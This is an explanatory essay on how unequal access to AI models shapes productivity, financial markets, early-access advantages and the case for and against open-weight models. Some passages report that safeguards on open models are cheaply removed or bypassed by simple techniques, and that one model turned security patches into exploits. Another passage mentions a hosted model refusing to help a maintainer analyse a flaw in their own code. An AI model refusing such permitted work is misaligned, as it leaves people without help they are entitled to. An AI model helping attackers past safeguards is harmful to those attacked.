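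People who use a stronger model don't always get a larger share of a deal. In the supply-chain simulations in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, more capable models tended to reach balanced deals rather than ones that favored one side. When the retail price doubled, which left more profit to divide, the buyer's share stayed fairly stable with GPT-5.2 but rose with two weaker models, especially GPT-4o-mini.

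### Three comparisons

Claims about the benefits of a better model often mix up three comparisons: a model against no model, a strong model against a weak one, and a model that only one side has against a model that everyone has. In a hypothetical example, two equally good firms compete for 100 contracts, and their bids score 50 points without a model, 60 with a weak one and 65 with a strong one. A firm expects to win 50 contracts if the bids score the same, and two more for each point by which it leads. With the strong model, it would therefore expect to win 80 contracts against a rival with no model, 60 against a rival with the weak one, and 50 against a rival that also has the strong one.

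| Firm A has | Firm B has | Score of A's bids | Contracts A wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | No model | 50 | 50 |
| Strong model | No model | 65 | 80 |
| Strong model | Weak model | 65 | 60 |
| Strong model | Strong model | 65 | 50 |

A strong model always raises the quality of A's bids by 15 points, which is good for the clients. But as B's model improves, the number of contracts A wins beyond an even split falls from 30 to zero. A still needs the strong model when B has one, because without it A would win only 20 contracts. Most studies measure something like bid quality. To find out who gains power over whom, researchers need to measure something like the number of contracts won, as Project Deal did with prices.

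### What a stronger model adds for a person at a desk

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) made two of these comparisons in one experiment. More than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their own professions, such as evaluating a vendor's contract. Some worked without AI, and the others each got one of 13 models at random. Experienced professionals graded the work, and participants earned $15 if it was acceptable and another $15 if it was good.

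Having any model made a large difference. People finished faster with AI, which raised their base pay per minute by 81%, and the average grade rose from 3.3 to 3.9 out of 7. The difference between models was much smaller. Each year of model progress cut the time a task took by about 8%, or two minutes of a 25-minute task. A person with a model three years newer than a colleague's would need about 22% less time than the colleague (1 − 0.92³).

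A stronger model did not improve people's grades. On analytical tasks, assisted workers averaged about 4.35 whichever model they used. Yet when Merali had the models do the same tasks alone, the stronger ones did much better work, and the best scored above 6. People with the best models handed in worse work than those models produced alone. They may not have recognised how good the drafts were, or may have preferred to finish quickly, since the base pay was the same however long they took.

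These results come from tasks of 20 to 60 minutes in a chat window with few tools. On tasks that involved several steps in other software, the benefit of AI was small and not statistically significant. Newer agents are much better at such work, so the experiment probably understates what a strong model can add now.

For people who edit everything themselves, practice may matter more than a better model. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that improving users' skill raised performance more than upgrading from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, participants least fluent with the AI gained little or did worse, but giving participants a conceptual map of the subject narrowed the differences in results.

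In Project Deal, where the agents acted alone, the choice of model affected the results, but the tone of the user's instructions had little effect. If that pattern holds more widely, unequal access will matter more as people hand whole tasks to agents and no longer limit the results to what they would have written themselves.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

The first good evidence on losing access came from Italy. OpenAI blocked Italian users on 31 March 2023, after the country's data protection authority found that ChatGPT broke privacy law, and restored the service on 28 April. Hardly anyone had expected the ban, so economists could compare Italians with people in similar countries who still had ChatGPT.

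*Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) studied 177 financial analysts who covered 112 Italian companies. About a third of the analysts worked in Italy, judging by their office phone numbers. During Italy's ban on ChatGPT, these analysts became 10.9% less likely to issue a forecast about a company, relative to foreign analysts covering the same company. The study compared analysts covering the same company because the ban may also have changed the companies' own prospects. The published version, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), adds that forecasts became less accurate. The negative effects were greater for analysts who appeared, from their earlier reports, to have used AI.

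Bid-ask spreads on Italian shares also widened during the ban, especially for companies with few analysts and few institutional investors. The spread is the gap between the highest price a buyer offers for a share and the lowest price a seller will take, and traders widen it when they fear that the other side knows more than they do. Bertomeu and colleagues concluded that small investors had been using ChatGPT, a cheap tool open to anyone, to understand company information and were at a greater disadvantage without it.

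However, the study inferred who used ChatGPT from who owned the shares. The estimated widening, about 1.5 standard deviations, is also surprisingly large for a product only four months old. Something else in the Italian market that month may have contributed to it.

Two versions of a study of programmers reached very different conclusions about the same ban. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) looked at more than 8,000 users of GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code. They reported that the output of Italian developers fell by about 50% for two business days and then recovered. They measured output by whether a developer published a new version of some software, which happened on only about 2.4% of days. Three broader measures of activity showed no significant fall, and developers who listed no employer or other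 organisation weren't affected.

*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) revised and replaced their first paper. It covered over 36,000 users, used broader measures, and found no significant effect on output overall, although Italians resolved fewer of the problems reported in their software. Less experienced programmers did better without ChatGPT. They were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two business days, and project owners accepted more of the changes they suggested.

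Kreitmeir and Raschky think that ChatGPT had been giving beginners code with errors they couldn't spot. They cite a test by Kabir and colleagues in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions were wrong, and readers overlooked the errors 39% of the time. The study covers only four working days after the ban, and programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool, or disguise their location to reach ChatGPT. Models have since become far better at programming, so a ban today would probably be worse for beginners. But plausible mistakes can still do the most harm to people who have trouble checking a model's answers.

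### Trading during ChatGPT outages

ChatGPT has also gone down for everyone at once. *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) found that share trading declined significantly during outages, especially in companies that had just published news. *Accounting for AI in the stock market* (Lee) found that trading on the New York Stock Exchange fell by roughly 6% over eight major outages between February and August 2023. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) found that small investors' trading volume fell by 5.6% during outages, which suggests that they were using ChatGPT too.

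Individual trades also moved prices less during ChatGPT outages, which Cheng and colleagues interpret as a sign that fewer well-informed people were trading. If so, ChatGPT had been giving its users an advantage over other traders. *How Stock Market Participants Use Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Ecker, Li and colleagues, 2025) also associates AI use with more informed trading and with lower liquidity, meaning shares were harder to trade without moving the price.

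These findings seem to conflict with those from Italy, where taking ChatGPT away appeared to increase the imbalance of information. An outage takes the tool from everyone for a few hours, while the Italian ban took it from Italians for four weeks and left it with foreigners trading the same shares. But competition from better-equipped foreigners doesn't seem to explain the harm in Italy, because spreads widened least in companies with many foreign shareholders, where such competition should have widened them most. The two studies also measured different things, so it remains unclear whether using ChatGPT reduced inequality among investors.

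### Hedge funds did better than other funds

The best evidence that AI users can outperform competitors over a long period comes from investment funds. *Generative AI and Asset Management* estimates that hedge funds that adopted generative AI earned 2% to 4% a year more than those that did not, after adjusting for risk. Other kinds of funds gained nothing from adopting it.

Any of these funds could have bought a ChatGPT subscription. The study attributes the hedge funds' advantage partly to their staff's skill with AI, so an organisation with skilled staff can gain a rare advantage from a tool available to everyone. However, the funds chose whether to adopt AI, and those that did may have been improving in other ways at the same time. Their use of AI made share prices more accurate but at first increased the information asymmetry between investors.

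In *AI-powered Analysts*, Kimbrough, Subasi and Yang found that analysts made more accurate earnings forecasts at brokerage firms that had integrated AI more fully. The benefit was larger for analysts with less experience of the company they were forecasting. AI could therefore narrow the gap between colleagues while widening the gap between their employer and a firm without it.

### Who gains most when everyone has the tool?

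In several well-known experiments, using a language model narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger performers. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied about 5,000 customer-support workers whose employer introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. With the assistant, workers resolved 14% more problems per hour on average. New and low-skilled workers resolved 34% more, while the most experienced gained little. The assistant was trained on past conversations and seemed to pass on the best workers' habits to the others. Noy and Zhang (2023) also found that weaker writers gained most from ChatGPT on professional writing tasks.

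Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) found that, on tasks that suited GPT-4, management consultants who had performed below average improved by 43% with the model, compared with 17% for those above average. On a task chosen to be beyond GPT-4, consultants with the model reached the wrong answer more often than those without it.

Weaker performers can also fall further behind. Otis and colleagues (2024) gave Kenyan small-business owners an AI adviser. It made no difference on average, because businesses already doing well improved and struggling ones did worse. The advice was open-ended, so owners had to judge which suggestions suited their business, whereas the customer-support tool suggested replies to familiar problems. The tutoring trials described earlier were just as mixed. AI seems to level performance when weaker workers can safely copy its suggestions, but much less reliably when using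 it well takes judgement they lack.

A tool can also help weaker participants without narrowing the gap between them and stronger ones. US government agencies must usually invite public comments before they make a rule, and well-funded organisations have long dominated this process. *Whose voice counts?* (Arsenault and Kreps, 2026) reports an experiment in which some participants wrote mock comments on a proposed policy with a language model's help and others wrote them unaided. AI made writing easier at every level of education, and reviewers gave the assisted comments higher ratings, but participants with less education did not gain more than the others.

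Arsenault and Kreps argue that such a gain can still matter more to people with less education, because officials may seriously consider only comments above a certain standard. If that standard is 6 out of 10, and AI raises one person's comment from 5 to 7 and another's from 7 to 9, the gap is still two points, but officials now seriously consider both. That benefit could disappear if agencies received so many polished comments that they raised the standard. The experiment also did not test whether any regulator would change a rule. Arsenault and Kreps found that AI did not improve people's understanding of the policy, which still depended mostly on education, so a participant could submit a good comment and be no better able to answer an official's question about it.

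If a tool helps weaker performers most, keeping it from them preserves a gap that sharing it would have narrowed. A support centre with experienced staff would gain little from exclusive use of the assistant in Brynjolfsson's study, but a new competitor with untrained staff would lose a lot by not having it.

### When everyone asks the same model

Some benefits of AI in financial markets may depend on only a few people having it. Cheng told Lee that AI had made share prices more accurate while relatively few investors used it, but that this might change once everyone used it. If all investors followed one tool, there would be "only one voice in the market", and its errors could push every trader in the same direction. Large institutions generally use several competing models, which reduces their dependence on any one company.

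Competing models may nevertheless give similar advice. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (Li and Yu, 2025) asked ten models from American, Chinese and European developers the same questions about environmental, social and governance (ESG) issues that human investors had answered in a survey. The models' forecasts of long-term investment returns had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point, compared with four to five points among the investors. The models also took a more favourable view of companies with good ESG records. In more than 36,000 analysts' reports, Li and Yu found that analysts who began using AI also became more optimistic about those companies. People who use similar tools may therefore lose the differences of opinion that let one of them see what the others have missed.

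When many people use the same model, the company that runs it can also gain power. *Information Aggregation in Markets with Analysts, Experts, and Chatbots* (Kuhle, 2024) analyses a theoretical market in which each trader has some private information about a share's true value and asks a chatbot for advice. The questions reveal a little of what each trader knows, and the chatbot's operator can combine this information. If 10,000 traders each have an estimate that is typically wrong by €5, and their errors are independent, the average of their estimates will typically be wrong by only about 5 cents (€5/√10,000 = €0.05).

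In Kuhle's model, the chatbot passes on what it has learned, so all the traders are better informed than they would be with human analysts' reports. But the operator knows more than any of them, even when every trader has the same access. The result assumes a single dominant chatbot and an operator free to study its customers' questions. Many business contracts restrict how a provider may use customers' data, and traders who understood the risk could keep their most valuable information out of their questions.

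## How long does the advantage of early access last?

The advantage of early access shrinks as other people get equally good models, which in 2026 has usually taken weeks or months. Outsiders cannot measure well how far a developer's public models lag behind its internal ones. The best open-weight models lag behind the best hosted models by four to seven months, according to recent estimates. A lead of that length matters little in routine office work, but it can determine who gets a patent.

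### From internal model to public release

Outsiders can see when a developer launches a model, but they rarely know when its staff began using it. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it about seven months later. In 2026, Glasswing members had Mythos Preview for nine weeks before the public could buy a model of the same class, and OpenAI's partners had GPT-5.6 for 13 days before its general release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announced that a limited set of organisations would get that later model first and paying users would get it "over the coming days". The nine weeks and 13 days exclude the time that the developers' own staff had the models before anyone else.

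The nonprofit METR, which tests AI systems, got unusual access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which includes a chart that scores internal and public models on one scale. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), dprkay, a user of the forum LessWrong, noticed that two internal models scored 1.6 to 1.7 points higher than public models with the same dates. At the chart's trend of 29 points a year, that gap is about three weeks of progress.

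This is an informal reading of a chart, and it assumes that the two models in each pair were versions of the same underlying model. An internal model with no public counterpart could be much further ahead. Outsiders cannot check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as that evidence could help competitors.

When models improve faster, the same difference in scores represents less time. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed since October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The 1.65 points that take three weeks at the current pace would have taken six weeks at half that pace. A developer can therefore release its models sooner than it used to and still keep the same lead in ability.

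### From hosted models to open weights

There are more data on open-weight models, because anyone can test them. The estimates below come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, except for the August one. The UK's AI Security Institute made that estimate, and Semafor reported it in *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

| Published | Ability compared | Lag of the best open-weight models |
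|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | General, January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| May 2026 | General, January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| August 2026 | Cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026 | Understanding photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

For its general estimates, Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score. For each day, it takes the best open-weight model available and finds the most recent day on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. It counts the time between the two days as the lag and averages the lags over the whole period.

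Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6, above GPT-5's 150.0 but below the 153.5 that Google's Gemini 3 Pro had reached on 18 November 2025. Judged by these scores alone, Kimi would have been at the frontier until 17 November, so it was about five months behind at release. If no better open-weight model had appeared, the lag would have grown to more than six months by the end of May.

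Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch recalculates them many times from random samples of the test results, and treats an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the older model in at least 5% of the recalculations. This looser test gives the average lag of four months, while requiring a higher score outright gives six. Kimi was more than eight months behind if the lag is counted from the release of GPT-5, the model it had actually overtaken. Lags from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies used the same rule.

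A lag also doesn't show how far ahead the best model is now. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) uses a different index and measures each lag from the first proprietary model that scored at least as well as the open one. In June, the open-weight GLM-5.2 was only 3.4 months behind by this measure, because it matched GPT-5.4. But it scored 51, while the newly released Fable 5 scored 60.

Epoch AI gives two reasons the true gap may be larger than its estimate. Open-weight models tend to do worse on tests with private questions, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily to public tests. The index also leaves out unreleased models, so it compares open-weight models with the best released ones, which may be well behind the best in existence.

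### Why the same lag can mean a bigger gap

METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds 50% of the time. A task's length is how long it takes a human expert, however quickly the model works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first estimates each task's length, then fits a curve relating each model's chance of success to that length.

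Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon on these tasks, which are mostly software work, now doubles about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a model L months ahead can complete tasks 2^(L/3.6) times as long. METR's first estimate, in March 2025, was a doubling about every seven months, which gives much smaller ratios.

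| Lag | Ratio of task lengths, doubling every 3.6 months | Ratio of task lengths, doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 4 months | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 6 months | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 12 months | 10.1 | 3.3 |

Someone who has stayed six months behind the leader could therefore once handle tasks a little over half as long as the leader's, but can now handle tasks less than a third as long. Even if the doubling time stays at 3.6 months, the difference in hours will keep growing. The best public models now reach 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, so a model six months behind would reach about 8.5 hours. If the trend continued for another year, the figures would be 272 and 86 hours, and the difference would have grown from 18.5 hours to 186 while the ratio stayed at 3.2.

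The doubling time is more reliable than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A 10% change would put the six-month ratio between 2.9 and 3.6. By contrast, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours). An error that affects all models equally, such as overestimating how long people take, cancels out of the ratio.

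However, a model that can do tasks three times as long is not three times as useful. Equal ratios of task length don't represent equal steps in difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute ones was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

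Time horizons are also a poor measure of judgement, because most of the tasks have answers that a computer can check. METR has begun testing more open-ended work. When it asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of the six, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index, met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

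The gap between tests and ordinary work may be very large. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared company data on how staff use AI with estimates extrapolated from METR's trend. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated task lengths were 33 times those in OpenAI's data and 41 times those in Google's. Some of the difference may come from requests that no model could have fulfilled. But Naam also found that task length at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the trend predicted. If that is typical, being six months behind is a smaller disadvantage in everyday work than the ratio of 3.2 suggests.

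### When a few months matter

Some advantages expire almost at once. If a hedge fund's model analyzes a company's results faster than other traders' models do, the fund can buy shares before the price rises. By the next day the information is in the price and has no further trading value. The fund keeps its profit, but has to be faster again when the next company reports. A four-month lead would cover one or two rounds of quarterly results.

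Ordinary productivity gains last longer, but they stop being an advantage when competitors catch up. Suppose a stronger model saves an accounting firm $5,000 of staff time a month, and its rival gets the same model four months later. By then the first firm is $20,000 ahead. After that, both save the same amount, and competition may lead them to pass much of the saving on to clients.

A patent can outlast the lead that produced it by many years. It usually runs for up to 20 years from filing, and most countries grant it to whoever files first. Two drug companies might be looking for the same compound, each with a 10% chance of finding it in any month once the company has a strong enough model. If they get the model at the same time, each has an even chance of being first. If one gets it four months early, it has a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴) of finding the compound before the other starts. In the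 remaining 66% of cases, the two are evenly matched from then on, so the early company's overall chance of being first is about 67%.

The value of the head start depends on how hard the discovery is. With a 1% chance of success each month, the same four months would raise the early company's odds only from 50% to 52%, but with a 50% chance each month, its odds would rise to 97%. Early access therefore matters most for discoveries that a new model makes easy, because the first users can claim many of them before anyone else starts looking. The patent might still be worth little, because most drug candidates fail in trials and a competitor may find a different compound that treats the same disease.

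Credit for a scientific discovery also goes mainly to whoever makes it first, and that credit does not expire. A mathematician who gets an equally good model a month after a rival can check or improve the rival's proof, but can no longer be the first to prove the theorem.

A company can also use a short lead to win customers who then find it expensive to leave. Suppose a clinic signs up for the first good AI records system, and four months later a competitor offers an equally good one for $500 a year less. If moving the records and retraining staff would cost $2,000, the clinic would need four years to recover the cost of switching. The first supplier can therefore keep charging more after its technical advantage is gone. This is harder if customers can easily export their data, or if they expected the problem and signed short contracts.

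In cybersecurity, the lasting benefit of early access is the flaws that defenders fix before the lead ends. The October estimate in Epoch AI's list put the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, level with the closed models of about March or April, around the time Project Glasswing began. Epoch also found that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks after Mozilla published the fixes but before users received them. It did this for six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders therefore had about half a year before a model with those skills was available to everyone, but clearing the backlog of reported flaws in open-source software would take years.

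### Do falling prices solve the problem?

A common reply to worries about early access is that last year's best model soon becomes cheap enough for nearly everyone, and there is good evidence for this. In January 2025, less than two months after OpenAI fully released its reasoning model o1, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost, according to Epoch AI. In August 2025, Epoch found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics chips matched the best models from a year earlier or less. Anthropic's prices for its restricted Mythos models have also fallen by about two-thirds since April 2026.

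The reply is convincing for any task with a fixed standard, such as explaining a blood test accurately, because people have to wait only until a model that good becomes affordable. Faster progress helps them, because abilities that would once have taken many years to appear at all may be affordable within a few. On this view, a year's delay is a small drawback, since people still get tools that most of them could never have developed themselves.

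That argument is much less convincing when people compete, because the expensive models keep improving too. On METR's trend, a firm using last year's best model faces rivals whose models can complete software tasks ten times as long. Naam's figures suggest a smaller practical difference, but the firm with the older model would still be behind.

Lower prices also do not undo what early users have already secured. A competitor that gets the same model free a year later still needs the patent holder's permission to sell a compound that an early user patented.

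## Do openly released models close the gap?

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer decide who uses it. Open-weight models therefore reach people whom trusted-access programmes and national bans exclude, usually four to seven months after hosted models with similar abilities appear. The best open-weight models come close to the leading models on much ordinary professional work but remain far behind on long, difficult tasks. They are cheap to use through a hosting company but expensive to run privately, so they give the most independence to organisations with engineers and large computing budgets. Criminals also get these models and can remove their safeguards.

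### The case for open weights

Supporters of open weights argue that people should not need continuing permission from a company or government to use such an important tool. On 16 June 2026, four days after the US government barred foreigners from Fable 5, the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) judged its overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, a hosted model from December 2025. A German company that had lost access to Fable 5 could download GLM-5.2, though weaker than Fable 5, and keep using it whatever the US government, the Chinese government or Z.ai decided later.

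Users who hold a model's weights are also free from a provider's rules. *GLM-5.3* (Cornelißen, 2026) mentions a commercial model that refused to help an open-source maintainer analyse a flaw in their own code. A downloaded model might refuse too, but the maintainer could retrain it without asking anyone.

Retraining can also fit a model to a particular job or language. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba, on computers in the United States, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). One assistant handles about 80,000 interactions a day with guests and hosts. AI Singapore, a national research programme, has built models for Southeast Asian languages by further training open-weight models from Google, Meta and Alibaba. Anyone with the weights, enough text and some computing power can try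 to adapt a model to Burmese or Khmer, without waiting for a hosted model's developer to decide that the language is worth the effort.

An organisation that runs a model on its own computers can keep its questions private. In Kuhle's theoretical market, a chatbot's operator became better informed than any trader by combining all the traders' questions. If each trader ran a separate copy of an open model, no operator would see the questions. Gupta, in *Amazon’s Ergo puts a price on keeping AI data in house*, reports that businesses accept weaker performance and higher running costs for such privacy.

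Outside researchers can examine an openly released model's internal workings and repeat an experiment years later on the same version. With a hosted model, they depend on the provider's cooperation, and the provider may replace the version they studied. But models are hard to understand even with the weights, and nobody can reliably tell from them how a model will behave in every situation.

Open weights also hold prices down, because several companies can host the same model and compete for customers. Amazon charges $1 per million input tokens and $3 per million output tokens for its new open-weight model Ergo, according to TrustList's *Ergo*. Summarising the 120,000-token report from the first section in 2,000 tokens would cost about 13 cents with Ergo and $1.30 with Fable 5 at its launch price. The developer of a closed model can't easily charge ten times as much for work that an open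 model does equally well.

### Four meanings of democratisation

People often say that open release democratises AI. *Democratising AI* (Seger et al., 2023) distinguishes four meanings of "democratise": letting more people use AI, letting more people help develop it, spreading its profits more widely, and giving more people a say in its governance. Progress on one can leave the others unchanged or set them back.

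Publishing a model's weights helps developers most. A university that could never afford to train a large model can modify a published one, and a start-up can build a product on it. A free chat app may do more for people who only want to use a model, since most people have no way to run one with hundreds of billions of weights.

Openly released models have a mixed effect on profits. Bot Mutiny reports that neither Airbnb nor the food delivery company DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer for the models they used. Money that might have gone to a developer stayed with two large American companies, though cheaper models could also help small firms survive against them.

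The decision to release a model openly can be as undemocratic as the decision to restrict it. Z.ai's managers alone decided to publish a model that is very good at hacking, and people in other countries who might suffer from the attacks had no vote. Once the weights are public, nobody can recall them, even if people later vote to do so. For this reason, Seger and colleagues treat governance, one of the four meanings, as the way to settle conflicts between the other three. Under their approach, a legitimate public process could choose open release for one model and restriction for another.

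### The case against

Opponents worry most that publication is irreversible. Z.ai could publish a safer version of its model, but attackers would simply keep the old one.

Attackers can also remove the safeguards from Z.ai's latest model for a few thousand dollars of computing, according to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Although $200 was enough to do this to Llama 2 70B, a criminal gang could easily afford the higher cost.

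Open release also helps rivals, because a competitor can build on a published model without paying for its training. Governments face a similar problem, because foreign armed forces can use these models too. The Chinese military can use Amazon's Ergo and the American military can use Alibaba's Qwen, and neither company can prevent it.

The House Homeland Security Committee also describes an attack that breached several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions within days of each other in late September and early October. According to press reports the committee cites, the attacker used an open-source hacking tool developed in China and powered by a DeepSeek model. The case is good evidence that criminals use open models, but it doesn't show whether this attacker would have failed without one.

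### Marginal risk and the case of GLM-5.3

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed judging open models by marginal risk, the harm that release adds beyond what people could already do with existing tools. An investigator would first specify the threat, then establish how much of that harm already occurs and how well existing defences work. The next steps would be to assess what open models add, how easily defenders could adapt, and which assumptions the answer depends on. They examined earlier studies of misuse and found too little evidence to establish the marginal risk.

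The evidence about hacking is now better. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. According to the developer's own figures, which Cornelißen reproduces, it improved only moderately on GLM-5.2 at finding flaws, from 77.2 to 84.5 on CyberGym. Its score rose from 29 to 105 on the two-hour version of ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into attacks. The release therefore added most to the ability that is more useful to attackers.

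Independent testers broadly agree that GLM-5.3 is strong. The security firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded from an openly available model, but it was still behind those of the leading closed models.

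Cornelißen argues that releasing GLM-5.3 helps attackers less than the headlines imply, because anyone who can afford the hardware to run it could also have spent $20 on access to a better hosted model. This is right about ability and cost, but the hosted model would often refuse to help. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but never succeeded against Claude models with their safeguards on. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and has an interest in showing that its restrictions matter. Even so, most of the added risk from the release probably comes from this difference in safeguards.

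How much GLM-5.3 helps an attacker depends on the crime. It adds almost nothing for writing convincing phishing emails, because older open models already do that well, but it helps much more with turning a newly published security fix into a working attack. Defenders gain as well, as Fasano and colleagues acknowledge, especially organisations that Anthropic and OpenAI have not approved. Whether attackers or defenders benefit more depends on how fast defenders can repair flaws and install the fixes.

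It is also hard to assign the risk to one release. GLM-5.3 has the same base as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai achieved the entire improvement through further training. Others with enough skill and computing power could in principle have done the same with the weights of GLM-5.2. On that view, withholding GLM-5.3 would have delayed the danger rather than prevented it, and some of the risk came with the June release, before anyone could measure it.

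Judging each release separately can hide a large cumulative increase in harm. If each of six releases increased successful attacks by 10% over the one before, none might seem alarming, but together they would increase attacks by 77% (1.1⁶ ≈ 1.77).

One compromise is to delay publication. Z.ai used a two-week delay for safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Such delays give testers time to warn people, but fixes reach users too slowly for much to be repaired in that time.

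### How good are the best open models now?

Amazon released Ergo on 1 December 2026 and published a comparison with other open and closed models. The selection below includes Kimi K3.1 Pro, Moonshot's strongest model in the comparison, and Mistral Large 4, which has a trillion weights. Higher scores are better. Amazon drew the first two tests, which are private, from work in its own businesses.

| Test | Ergo (open) | Kimi K3.1 Pro (open) | GLM-5.3 (open) | Mistral Large 4 (open) | Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | Claude Fable 5.2 (closed) |
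|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's software engineering tasks | 65.4 | 58.6 | 44.3 | 39.4 | 85.3 | 78.7 |
| Amazon's very long tasks | 20.5 | 13.1 | 9.7 | 7.5 | 60.1 | 72.6 |
| DeepSWE (programming) | 74.2 | 77.9 | 69.5 | 59.1 | 71.3 | 75.2 |
| GDPval-AA (professional work) | 86.2 | 89.0 | 87.4 | 86.7 | 90.8 | 84.4 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | 21.3 | 35.7 | 5.7 | 3.1 | 61.2 | 70.2 |

On the professional work test, all four open models beat Fable 5.2 and came within five points of Opus 5.5, so someone who needs a decent business report loses little by using an open model. But on very long tasks, the best open model scored less than a third of what Fable 5.2 did. People increasingly use agents for these tasks, and a firm with a closed model could finish work that a competitor's agent using an open model would not.

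The choice of test also affects which open model looks best. Ergo leads the open models on all three of Amazon's private tests, but Kimi leads on eight of the nine public ones. Amazon (2026) considers its private tests more objective because it kept their data out of training. But Amazon chose the private tasks, which may resemble the work it designed Ergo to do. Amazon ran most of the tests itself, although the professional work category includes some results from independent leaderboards.

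Price makes the open model more attractive. Ergo costs a tenth as much as Opus 5.5 on the software engineering test, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026). Ergo averages $1.41 per task, so Opus would cost about $14. Over 1,000 tasks, a company would save about $12,700 by choosing Ergo but have 199 more failures. Opus is the better buy if each failure costs more than about $64, which could be less than an hour of an American programmer's time. Where programmers earn less, failures cost less to fix, so Ergo is more likely to be the better buy.

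The price difference between open models is much smaller. Kimi K3.1 Pro cost $1.58 per task on the same test and took 21.7 minutes, compared with 14.3 minutes for Ergo.

### What it costs to run one

Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights. At two bytes each, they take up about 2.2 terabytes (TB), more than most personal computers can store, let alone hold in working memory. Compression uses fewer bits per weight but makes the model somewhat less accurate. TrustList lists a 626-gigabyte (GB) version that uses about four bits per weight.

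Ergo is a mixture of experts, a model divided into many parts of which only a few are active at a time. It uses only about 55 billion of its weights, or 5%, for each token, but the computer has to keep all of them in memory because the next token may need different parts. A host with thousands of customers can use that memory day and night and divide its cost among them, while a small firm running the model alone has to pay for all of it, even when no one is using it.

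A server with eight NVIDIA H200s, a chip common in data centres, has 1,128 GB of memory (141 GB per chip). That is enough for the 626 GB version of Ergo, with about 500 GB left for the text it is working on. Rental prices vary, but at an assumed $3 an hour per chip, the server would cost $24 an hour, or about $17,500 a month if it ran continuously. The monthly cost would be about $11,700 at $2 an hour per chip and about $29,200 at $5.

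For $17,500, the same firm could pay Amazon to summarise about 139,000 of the 120,000-token reports, or more than 4,500 a day. Its own server would be cheaper only if it processed more than that, which means reading over 6,300 tokens every second without a break. Few organisations have so much work, and one server might not keep up. Paying an engineer to maintain the server would raise the break-even point further.

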